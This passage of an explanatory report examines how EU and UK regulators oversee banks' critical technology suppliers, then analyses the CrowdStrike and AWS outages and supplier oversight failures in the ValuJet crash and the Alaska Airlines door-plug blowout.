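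| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion | None |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange | None |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Financial data, software and payments | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, SAP | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

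The four cloud companies and Bloomberg are on both lists. The suppliers in the UK's second group are more specialised. BlackRock is best known as an asset manager, but it also sells Aladdin, a system that other financial institutions use to manage their investments. Form3 processes payments and runs its service on several clouds at once, so that it can continue if one of them fails. This is a practical example of diversity, but the dependencies still overlap, because a payments company on the list may rely on cloud companies that are also on it.

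Neither list includes a company whose main business is AI models, although some of the listed cloud companies also sell access to such models. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, EU officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), but they gave no timetable. Earlier in 2026, a UK parliamentary committee urged the Treasury to designate AI and cloud companies, according to FIN.'s *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). CrowdStrike is not on either list, despite its faulty update of July 2024.

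### Early oversight and its costs

Regulators do not appear to have published findings about any designated supplier by early December 2026. UK oversight of the first four suppliers had begun less than five months before. EU oversight started earlier. According to *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026), PwC Legal's summary of the EU authorities' annual report, the EBA became lead overseer of all 19 suppliers, and the authorities drafted oversight plans for 2026 and set up examination teams by the end of 2025.

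The lack of published findings is weak evidence about the suppliers' resilience. DORA does not require the overseer to publish its recommendations. The overseer must normally disclose penalties and the names of suppliers that fail to answer a recommendation properly, but if a supplier accepts a long list of criticisms, the public may never learn of them. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether the oversight has improved anything.

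Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major ICT incidents in 2025, and nearly a third began with a failure at a third party, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. Only 10% of the incidents involved cyber security, and the direct effect on clients and transactions was generally limited, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. These figures show that supplier failures are common, but they are less useful for measuring concentration. If one cloud outage leads thirty banks to file reports, it may look like thirty separate incidents rather than one shared failure.

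In the EU, designated suppliers pay for their oversight through fees that are proportional to their turnover and must cover the full cost. The UK regulators have not yet decided how to charge. On 24 November 2026 they asked for views by 19 January 2027 on the principles for charging, how to measure a supplier's size, the fee model and how to calculate each fee. They also asked for data on suppliers' income from important services to the financial sector. Financial News reported that the request extends to companies that think they may be designated later.

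### Differences in scope and the 2026 cooperation agreement

The EU and UK regimes use the word "critical" differently. The EU authorities designate a supplier or subcontractor on the basis of its ICT services alone. The overseer then concentrates on the services that support critical or important functions, but can look at others if it needs to. The UK regime can include suppliers of any kind of service, but it oversees only those of a supplier's services that matter to the financial system. According to Wraight, the UK government expects the number of designations to remain small, although the law sets no limit.

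For suppliers outside ICT, the EU still relies on rules for their clients. In September 2026 the EBA published new guidelines on how financial institutions should manage such suppliers (Morrison Foerster, *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management*, 2026). If a cash-transport company served most of a country's banks, the guidelines would cover how those banks managed it, but DORA would not let the authorities designate it. The UK Treasury could designate such a company if a failure would threaten financial stability.

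| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| Test | Four criteria, with thresholds at the first step | Threat to financial stability or confidence |
| Type of service | ICT | Any |
| Standards for the supplier | Recommendations, which it may reject with reasons | Binding rules and directions |
| Financial penalty | Up to 1% of daily turnover for failing to cooperate | None |
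| Power to stop a service | Orders to the clients | Restrictions on the supplier |
| Designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |

The UK has stronger powers to tell a supplier what to do, while the EU can financially penalise one that refuses to provide information. It is hard to say which will matter more. The cloud companies have promised to cooperate with both regimes, but a dispute over an expensive change would test the regimes better than the first round of meetings.

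In January 2026 the European authorities signed a memorandum of understanding with the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA on overseeing critical suppliers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that the memorandum supports coordination and information sharing. This makes sense because the two sides oversee several of the same companies, and a fault in a shared system could affect both the EU and the UK. Each side still makes its own designations and enforces its own law, so a supplier could receive conflicting demands. Bloomberg's European director responded to the company's UK designation by calling for "a coherent global approach".

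### Endorsement, complacency and continued concentration

Designation may look like an endorsement. Banks could choose a designated supplier over a smaller rival because they think regulatory oversight makes it safer, and this would make the concentration worse. The FCA says that designation is not the same as authorisation, the permission that banks need to operate, and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. The UK rules also forbid a designated supplier from suggesting that the regulators have endorsed it.

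Even if a supplier is banned from advertising its designation, banks may still take designation as a sign of resilience. They may be partly right, because effective oversight should make a supplier more resilient than it was. Business Quarter reported that the EU official in charge of DORA oversight said AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime. These companies may see a commercial advantage in designation, or they may expect to be designated anyway and want to influence how it works. But designation also brings fees, inspections and extra work, which make a supplier less competitive, and nobody has yet shown whether these drawbacks outweigh the commercial advantage.

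Banks may also become less careful once a regulator is watching their supplier, which resembles the moral hazard that Ennis and Price saw in the Fed's 1985 loan. Regulators answer that financial firms keep all their existing duties. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) likewise advises firms to keep testing how they would cope with disruption and to review their contracts and exit plans.

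That answer is legally sound, but it doesn't prove that firms will put in the same effort. DORA offers a better safeguard, because regulators must tell clients about the risks behind a recommendation and can act against a client that ignores them. There may also be little effort to lose if banks could not enforce their right to inspect cloud companies, in which case an EBA inspection provides a check that was often missing.

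The objection that concentration remains is the hardest to answer, because neither regime tries to remove it. Banks can keep using the same four cloud companies, and those companies don't need a regulator's approval to increase their market share. In November 2026, a year after the EU published its list, the European Central Bank warned that a cyber incident at one big technology company could harm many euro area banks. About one in five cyber incidents at those banks had started with a third party, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

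Supporters of oversight can reply that breaking up the concentration would be expensive and that better suppliers also reduce the risk. Asensio and colleagues' result on recovery speed gives this some support, at least where a stoppage does systemic harm only if it lasts a full trading day. Testing and incident plans are sensible ways to speed up recovery. But as the ten-bank example showed, a shared supplier may have to be several times as reliable as separate ones to make up for the concentration. Regulators have not said how much more reliable they expect designated suppliers to become.

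DORA gives the overseer one way to make the concentration less dangerous without reducing it. Because the overseer examines how easily clients can move their data and software, it could press a cloud company to use common formats and make leaving cheaper. Banks would then have a more realistic exit plan, even if most never used it. The benefit would be greatest if the cloud company failed slowly, and it would depend on other suppliers having enough spare capacity to take the banks that left.

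## The CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services outages

Exit plans help most when a supplier fails slowly, but two large recent technology outages began within minutes. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) made one of its main databases unreachable, and many other services then failed. Both companies published detailed reports on what went wrong. A backup that worked well in one outage could be useless in the other.

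### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's main product includes a program called the sensor, which runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. That part loads early to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It released new versions of the program in stages, first on its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files of detection rules, which contained settings rather than program code and told the sensor which new patterns of attack to look for. CrowdStrike ran automatic checks on these files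 but did not release them in stages, and customers had little control over when they arrived.

The flaw dated from February 2024, when a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for almost five months because every rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, reached an invalid part of the computer's memory, and crashed Windows.

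CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but always with rules that accepted anything in the 21st field. A program checked each new file against the written definition, which listed 21 inputs, so the file passed. Nobody ran the new rule on a real sensor before its release. The company was also confident because four earlier rules had worked, but none of them had used the 21st field.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many of those devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies. A risk estimate based on CrowdStrike's share of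 Windows computers would therefore have been far too low.

### Staged release and its limits

In a staged release, a supplier sends an update to a small group of machines and checks for problems before sending it to larger groups. This would have worked well in July 2024 because the crashes came quickly. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that received the file and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases its rules this way and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

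Staged release is much weaker against a defect that stays hidden. The February version of the sensor went through every stage with the flaw because nothing had yet triggered it. Customers who had deliberately stayed a version or two behind were safe only if their version was older than that one. An update that slowly corrupts records could also reach everyone before the first group notices.

Customers who delay a security software update remain unprotected against the new attacks it is designed to stop. If customers alone decide how long to wait, each has a reason to let the others go first. A supplier can avoid this problem by assigning customers to groups that receive the update in turn, but it then has to decide who takes the early risk, and a hospital would be a poor choice.

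### Repairing the machines

Withdrawing the file, a rollback to an earlier version, did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file. Restarting several times fixed some machines. On the rest, someone had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and find and delete the faulty file, following the steps in Microsoft's *KB5042421*.

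Encryption made repairs harder, because a computer with an encrypted disk might require a recovery key before it would start in safe mode. TechTarget reported that some organisations could not readily get their keys because of the outage. Servers rented from a cloud company also needed repair, but staff could do this remotely by attaching the server's disk to a working machine and deleting the faulty file, or by restoring a copy of the disk from before the update.

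CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, and Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. CrowdStrike corrected its mistake in a little over an hour, but its customers took about ten days to recover fully. The slow part was reaching every copy of the software, as it is in a recall of aircraft software.

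### The AWS failure of 20 October 2025

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with several separate "availability zones", so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as the company's most popular region. It disrupted services including the messaging app Signal and Amazon's own video streaming, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

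The fault was in the addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that AWS sells to customers and also uses to run many of its other services. Computers find each other on the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into a numerical address. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS uses software to update them. One program, the planner, draws up lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the enactor, install the lists, each from a different zone. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) describes how two of these copies interfered with each other:

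1. One enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use and began to install it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer lists, and a second enactor quickly installed one of them.
3. The first enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new list with its old one. It had made its check too early to prevent this.
4. The second enactor ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old list, which was now the one in use. DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address.
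5. The deletion also left the records in a state that no enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

The databases were still there, but other systems could not find them. AWS had installed three enactors so that updates would continue if one stopped, but having more than one also made it possible for two of them to interfere with each other.

### How the failure spread

Engineers identified the cause within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but by then the failure had spread to services that depend on DynamoDB.

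| Service | What failed | Approximate time from the start of the outage to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB (database) | Programs could not find its address | 3 hours |
| EC2 (rented servers) | New servers would not start, or started without working connections | 14 hours |
| Network Load Balancer (shares traffic among servers) | Some connections failed | 14 hours |
| Lambda (runs small programs on demand) | Errors and delays | 14.5 hours |
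| Redshift (data analysis) | Some customers' systems got stuck waiting for replacement servers | 28 hours |

Servers that were already running continued to work. To start new ones, AWS relies on management software that uses DynamoDB to check each physical machine every few minutes. When those checks failed, the software gradually lost its record of which machines it could use. Once DynamoDB returned, the software tried to re-register all the machines, but there were so many that requests expired before it could complete them. The expired requests went back into the queue, and the software made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the system.

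New servers could then start, but a backlog in another system delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks tested these servers before their connections worked and marked them as faulty. The load balancers kept removing working capacity and putting it back until engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

About four-fifths of the outage occurred after AWS had fixed the original fault, which supports Asensio and colleagues' emphasis on fast recovery. AWS has since promised to test this recovery process and to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. It had earlier warning that DynamoDB failures spread, since its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a previous failure on the US east coast that also reached dependent services.

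The outage also affected some customers who kept everything in other regions. For about an hour and a half, certain ways of signing in to AWS's control panel failed outside Virginia too. Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because a defect sent each request to Virginia to look up the user's permissions. A company with all its servers in Europe might have had no reason to suspect either dependence, and an emergency plan that began with signing in to the control panel could have failed at the first step.

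AWS's customer support switched to its backup in another region as intended. But a system that held account details began to return invalid responses, which locked legitimate customers out of their support cases. AWS had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return invalid responses.

### What a backup would have done

The table shows how different backups would have worked in each outage for a company running Windows servers in AWS's Virginia region, with CrowdStrike's sensor on every server.

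| Backup | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AWS, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running servers in another zone of the same region | No help | Little help, because DynamoDB failed across the region |
| Running servers in another AWS region | No help | Useful, if they had current data and did not depend on Virginia |
| Running servers at another cloud company | No help | Useful, on the same conditions |
| Servers in the same region, switched off until needed | Useful, if they stayed off for the 78 minutes | No help, because new servers would not start reliably |
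| Servers in the same region with a different operating system | Useful | No help |
| A copy of each disk from before the failure | Useful for repair | No help |

Using a second cloud does not protect a customer from CrowdStrike's error, because the customer installs the same sensor on both. Protecting against such a common-cause failure requires running different software. CrowdStrike's Mac and Linux sensors did not crash, and a company that used another firm's security product on some of its servers would have kept those servers running.

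The switched-off servers complicate backup planning, because regulators and engineers usually prefer a hot standby, which is already running. In the AWS outage, a hot standby in another region was the best protection. But a hot standby receives updates along with the main system, so in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 it would have crashed at about the same time. A company that wants protection from both failures needs a running copy elsewhere and some way to keep that copy from receiving every update immediately.

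Even a second region can share software flaws with the first. After the outage, AWS turned off its address-updating software worldwide, which suggests that other regions ran the same program with the same flaw. The unlucky timing that triggered the flaw occurred only in Virginia, so customers who had copied their DynamoDB tables to other regions could use those copies throughout the outage, although the newest changes from Virginia arrived late.

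### The cost of a second cloud

A company that wants a second cloud ready to take over within minutes must pay for mostly idle servers, a second copy of its data, and the constant transfers that keep the copy current. It also needs staff who know both systems. A smaller standby is cheaper, but the company would have to add servers during an emergency, when other customers may want the same ones.

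Rewriting software can be the larger expense. Each cloud company has its own features and ways of connecting to them, so a program built around Amazon's DynamoDB database cannot move to Google's cloud without changes. Developers must either maintain two versions or use only the features both clouds offer, giving up some that made the first cloud attractive.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud company in a year. Using several clouds is more common, but still unusual among small and medium-sized customers. Large customers do it more often, although they usually still spend most of their money with one company. Customers cited fees for moving data out, technical differences, delays in sending data between clouds and a lack of skilled staff as obstacles, and many thought the benefits did not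 justify the expense and effort.

Figures on the use of several clouds also overstate how many companies have a backup. Suppose two clouds each fail independently for 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. A company that keeps its website on one and its customer database on the other needs both to work, so it is down for almost 18 hours a year. A company that can run its whole service on either cloud, and switch instantly, can expect about half a minute of downtime a year. Both count as users of two clouds, but the first is less reliable than if it used only one. In practice the second would be down for more than half a minute, because switching takes time and is a common source of errors.

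### Competition rules and cloud switching

The CMA concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. In 2024 Microsoft and AWS each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing and storage in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5% to 10%. Microsoft could charge AWS and Google more for some of its software than it charged some of its own cloud customers. A business that depends on that software may therefore pay extra to keep a backup on a rival cloud.

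The investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow the regulator to set binding rules for their cloud businesses. In March 2026 the board chose to rely on voluntary commitments first, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies agreed to give UK customers who switch at least 180 days to move their data out free of charge, even if they move only one service. Customers who use several clouds at once would pay lower transfer fees, and the companies would connect their data centres directly to those of rivals.

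Some of these steps follow the EU's Data Act, whose switching rules took effect in September 2025. According to the CMA, Microsoft has responded by charging no more than cost for standard transfers between clouds that a customer uses together, and AWS has published a register of the formats in which customers can export their data. The companies have also agreed to apply the common technical standards they adopt under the Act in the UK.

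Free switching makes an exit plan cheaper to carry out, but it doesn't help a customer during a 14-hour outage. Cheaper transfers between clouds help more in an outage because they reduce the cost of keeping a backup copy up to date. Customers would still have to pay for the idle servers and the second version of the software, so cheaper transfers will probably persuade only companies that were already close to buying a backup.

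*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October 2026 both companies had dropped their switching fees and connected their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds, and planned another review in spring 2027. It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, which could let the regulator act on the licensing prices. Mark Boost, head of the UK cloud company Civo, had already dismissed voluntary arrangements as ineffective, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. Civo competes with both companies and would gain from tougher rules, but the CMA itself had said the effect of the commitments "remains to be seen".

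The EU has moved towards binding rules. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed treating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large digital platforms, even though neither met the law's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The Commission confirmed the designations in December and gave the companies six months to comply, according to *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA* (Woollacott, 2026).

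Making it cheaper to switch cloud providers would not have prevented the CrowdStrike failure. The EU and UK regimes for banks' critical suppliers are more relevant, because they cover how a supplier releases updates. But CrowdStrike is not designated under either regime, so neither requires it to keep releasing updates in stages.

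## Aviation suppliers: the ValuJet crash and the Boeing door plug

Unlike CrowdStrike, which needed no regulator's approval to sell its software, a company that builds or operates airliners in the United States needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and is responsible for its suppliers' work as well as its own. Two accidents tested this arrangement. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed because of cargo that a maintenance contractor had mislabelled. In 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft that Boeing had built with a supplier's fuselage.

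### The chain of approvals

The FAA issues separate certificates for designing, building, flying and repairing aircraft.

| Certificate | What it approves | Holder in the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of an aircraft | McDonnell Douglas (DC-9), Boeing (737-9) |
| Production certificate | Building copies of that design under an approved quality system | Boeing |
| Airworthiness certificate | A particular aircraft as fit to fly | Each aircraft has its own |
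| Air carrier certificate | Running an airline | ValuJet, Alaska Airlines |
| Repair station certificate | Specified kinds of maintenance | SabreTech, ValuJet's contractor |

Spirit AeroSystems, which made the Alaska aircraft's fuselage, is missing from the table because it worked under Boeing's production certificate. Boeing had to ensure, through its quality system, that Spirit's parts matched the approved design. When FAA inspectors audited this "supplier control" at Spirit's factories, they were formally assessing Boeing, not Spirit. SabreTech had its own certificate and FAA inspector, but ValuJet was still responsible for the work it bought.

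The FAA can also authorise a company's employees to carry out some checks on its behalf, an arrangement known as delegation.

### How the oxygen generators got on board

ValuJet was a low-cost airline that started flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 52 by May 1996. It did only lighter maintenance itself and had contracts with 21 outside facilities, three of which did the heavy maintenance. In early 1996 it bought three used aircraft and sent them to one of those three facilities, SabreTech in Miami. The work included replacing old oxygen generators on two of the aircraft.

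An oxygen generator is a steel canister that supplies passengers' masks if the cabin loses pressure. Pulling on a mask removes a pin, which releases a spring-loaded hammer onto a small explosive charge. The charge starts a chemical reaction that gives off oxygen and can heat the canister to about 260°C. Anyone who takes out an unused generator is supposed to put a safety cap over the firing mechanism. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not make the rules, worked out what happened instead in *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997):

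1. SabreTech's mechanics removed about 144 generators, nearly all of them unused, and fitted no caps. SabreTech did not stock caps, its contract appeared to make ValuJet responsible for supplying them, and nobody ordered any.
2. Mechanics signed the work off as complete anyway. An inspector who knew about the caps also signed, after a colleague assured him that the parts department would deal with them.
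3. Most of the generators ended up in five cardboard boxes in the shipping area. Nobody told the staff there what they were.
4. A potential customer was due to visit, so a manager told the shipping staff to clear the floor. A stock clerk assumed from the generators' green tags that they were empty. He repacked them with some bubble wrap and had a colleague describe them on the shipping ticket as empty oxygen canisters.
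5. On 11 May ValuJet's staff loaded the boxes into the forward hold of Flight 592, along with three aircraft tyres. ValuJet had no permission to carry hazardous cargo of this kind.

At least one generator went off during loading or soon afterwards. The hold had no smoke detector or extinguisher because its designers expected any fire to run out of air, but the generators produced their own oxygen. In a later test with similar cargo, the temperature passed 1,700°C in under twelve minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Everglades about ten minutes after take-off, killing all 110 people on board.

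Green tags meant "repairable", and the generators should have had red tags, which meant scrap. The NTSB concluded that the right tags probably would not have helped, because the clerk sent both repairable and scrap parts back to customers. Safety caps on the generators very likely would have prevented the accident.

### Oversight of SabreTech

The NTSB named three probable causes. SabreTech had failed to prepare and label the generators properly, ValuJet had failed to oversee its contractors, and the FAA had failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds, which the NTSB had recommended in 1988. The NTSB's staff had first listed ValuJet's failings only as contributing factors, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). In the final report, the NTSB treated them as a cause because an airline that hires others to do its maintenance "cannot delegate its responsibility" for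 safety.

ValuJet assigned three representatives to the work at SabreTech, two of them contractors themselves, but the contract barred them from supervising SabreTech's employees. One said he had noticed generators without caps and had spent about three weeks trying to get a box of them moved. The SabreTech staff he named denied that he had raised the problem. ValuJet had also audited SabreTech in February 1996 and sent it a list of problems. SabreTech had not replied in writing by the time of the crash, and ValuJet did not have to audit it again until April 1998.

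Of the 587 people who worked on the three aircraft, about three-quarters came from outside labour companies, a further step removed from ValuJet. Only about a third of these workers held a mechanic's licence, compared with two-thirds of SabreTech's own employees. The rules required licences only for those in charge.

The FAA made 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet between 1993 and the crash but largely overlooked the airline's contractors. No inspector in charge of ValuJet's maintenance completed an inspection of SabreTech in that period. One started an inspection in January 1996 but left after a few hours to deal with another problem. SabreTech's own FAA inspector visited every week to ten days but was also responsible for 30 other certificate holders. The FAA's database did not reliably link problems at a repair station to the airlines that used it, so the inspectors for ValuJet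 and SabreTech could each have lacked information the other had.

The FAA's Atlanta office had asked for more inspectors as ValuJet grew. Its superiors refused because a staffing formula, which did not account for fast-growing airlines, showed that the office had enough. In February 1996 a report by FAA headquarters staff recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its certificate. The staff passed some of their concerns to Atlanta, but the office did not see the report until after the crash. Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, blamed "failure up and down the line", as Lopez reported in FlightGlobal.

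Before the ValuJet crash, a few days inspecting the contractor, SabreTech, might have been more useful to the FAA than another hundred inspections of the airline. Soon after the crash, five inspectors spent five days at SabreTech and found untagged parts, containers of unidentified fluid, overdue tool checks and no formal training programme for mechanics.

### Later rules on contracted maintenance

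ValuJet agreed to stop flying in June 1996 and restarted that September with a smaller fleet and fewer contractors. SabreTech gave up its Miami certificate in January 1997. The FAA told airlines to audit contractors that did substantial maintenance and to get its approval before using new ones. It also required its own inspectors to visit these contractors, but only once. The NTSB thought this inadequate and asked the FAA to watch contracted maintenance as closely as the work airlines did themselves.

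A federal rule adopted in 2015, 14 CFR 121.368, requires an airline to be "directly in charge" of scheduled maintenance and other safety-critical work done by contractors. The contractor must follow the airline's maintenance manual and work under the airline's supervision and control. The airline doesn't have to watch every task, but someone must be available when a contractor needs a decision. ValuJet's contract, which kept its representatives from supervising SabreTech's workers, would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

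The airline must also have written procedures for overseeing its contractors and give the FAA a list of those contractors, with their addresses and the type of work each one does. Without the list, an inspector may not know where the work is being done. DORA's registers are useful to bank supervisors for much the same reason.

Legal responsibility gives the airline a reason to look for problems such as a missing cap, and gives the FAA someone to hold to account, but it doesn't guarantee that the airline will notice them. For that, the airline has to employ enough people who know what to look for.

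### The missing bolts on Alaska Airlines 1282

A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some versions of an aircraft have an emergency exit. On the 737-9, four bolts stop the plug from sliding upward off its supports. On 5 January 2024, the left plug came off Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 at about 14,800 feet, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The NTSB found in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) that the bolts had been missing since Boeing built the aircraft and that the plug had gradually moved upward over earlier flights.

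Spirit had installed the plug and its bolts in Wichita, Kansas. The fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on 31 August 2023, and the next day Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. One of Spirit's suppliers had installed the rivets, so Spirit's contract workers at Renton had to repair them.

The rivet repair took nearly three weeks. A mechanic working for Spirit recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's inspectors found them "just painted over". Spirit later said he had confused the aircraft with another one. Spirit then declared the rivets acceptable as they were, but Boeing disagreed.

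Replacing them meant opening the plug, which only Boeing's staff were allowed to do. Boeing required a "removal record" whenever anyone disturbed finished work, listing the steps for putting everything back and the inspections needed afterwards. On 17 September someone noted in Boeing's internal tracking system that any removal would need a record first. By late the next morning the plug was open, but nobody had created the record.

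The door-team member who normally opened plugs was on leave. On the evening of 19 September, when no door-team members were on duty, somebody closed the plug without its bolts. A photograph from that evening shows three of the four bolt positions empty, with the fourth out of view. Workers then covered the plug with insulation and wall panels. The next day an inspector approved the rivet job after checking that others had signed for each step, a check that did not involve looking at the aircraft. None of the employees who gave evidence said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

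Because nobody recorded the door plug's removal, nobody inspected the work either, as the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains. Boeing's system called for an inspection when someone recorded a removal, so it offered little protection if they forgot. At SabreTech, by contrast, workers signed for work that nobody had done. An auditor who checks only the paperwork can easily miss both problems.

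Boeing's procedure had worked on other occasions. Since 2018 its staff had documented 62 plug openings or removals on 28 aircraft. But the instructions were more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions on when to write a record. Boeing had revised them 11 times in ten years. It had also hired many people with no manufacturing experience since 2022, and taught door-team members mainly by having them watch colleagues do routine jobs. Boeing kept no record of who had learned to open a plug.

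### What the NTSB concluded about Boeing and the FAA

The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. The bad rivets came from Spirit, but Boeing was responsible for the removal process that failed. The accident shows that a supplier's defect can still cause trouble during its repair, even after the buyer catches it. This repair involved two companies, several shifts and a task that few people knew how to do.

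The NTSB also found that weak FAA surveillance had contributed to the accident. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing and the FAA had dealt with 16 rule breaches involving the removal procedure, nine of which Boeing had reported itself. Yet FAA audits at Renton in the year to September 2023 produced 68 findings of possible violations, and none referred to that procedure. The FAA's system for planning audits did not detect the pattern, and the agency normally destroyed records of violations five years after closing a case. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, said the problems "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News.

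The FAA had also conducted 16 supplier control audits at Spirit's factories that year, 12 of them in Wichita. These audits and checks on individual products found 27 possible violations, which Boeing drew up plans to correct. The FAA's oversight had therefore extended to the supplier, as it had failed to do in ValuJet's case, but inspections at Spirit could not reveal what would happen to the plug at Renton.

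### The production cap and the purchase of Spirit

The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same model until their plugs had passed inspection. Later that month, it barred Boeing from expanding production of the 737 MAX family, which includes the 737-9, beyond 38 aircraft a month. In October 2025, the FAA raised the limit to 42 after reviewing the production lines.

Boeing had been building about 30 to 38 aircraft a month before the accident, so the cap mainly limited growth. A cap is easier to use than a shutdown because airlines can keep flying their existing aircraft, although they wait longer for new ones. It still gives Boeing a strong financial reason to satisfy the FAA. Financial regulators have no established equivalent for cloud companies, but the UK's power to restrict a critical supplier's services might allow one, such as a temporary ban on taking new financial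 clients.

The FAA also required Boeing to write a plan to improve quality. Boeing agreed to track six measures more closely, including hours of rework and the number of unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory. It simplified the removal procedure, and new door-team members must now perform each task ten times under supervision. It also began designing a plug that workers cannot cover with wall panels until two extra safety catches are in place. This redesign may be the most dependable of the changes because it doesn't rely on workers remembering to fill in a form.

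In December 2025 Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit, two decades after selling the Wichita operation that became Spirit. Airbus took over much of the work Spirit did for it. Boeing can now change how Wichita works without negotiating a contract, and it should have fewer disputes over who must fix a rivet. But the bolts went missing in Boeing's own factory, so owning Spirit would not have prevented that mistake. Boeing had also tightened its control before the purchase by requiring fuselages to pass more inspections before leaving Wichita. J. Todd Inman, an NTSB board member, urged Boeing to include Spirit in its safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and reducing risks. The FAA will require Boeing to have such a system by 2027.

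### Delegation and the limits of FAA staffing

Both accidents support the rule of keeping responsibility with the certificate holder. ValuJet could not avoid blame by pointing to SabreTech, and the FAA could put pressure on Boeing without proving which worker left out the bolts. But the rule prevents accidents only if the holder can inspect its supplier and the regulator can inspect both. In these two cases they all had access but lacked the time, the knowledge or the records to use it well. This is a reason for caution about banks' new rights to inspect cloud companies.

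The FAA had only five inspectors assigned to the 737 line when Boeing built the Alaska Airlines aircraft. If each worked 20 days a month and did nothing but inspect aircraft, they would have had about three inspector-days per aircraft. After the accident, the agency began hiring more than 15 extra inspectors for Boeing and its suppliers, but even with them it could not check every bolt.

The main argument for delegating certification work to manufacturers is that the FAA would need many more staff and much more money to do it all itself. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate committee that this would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. A manufacturer's engineers also know the design better than a government inspector could. To replace them, the FAA would probably have to recruit many of its experts from the manufacturers.

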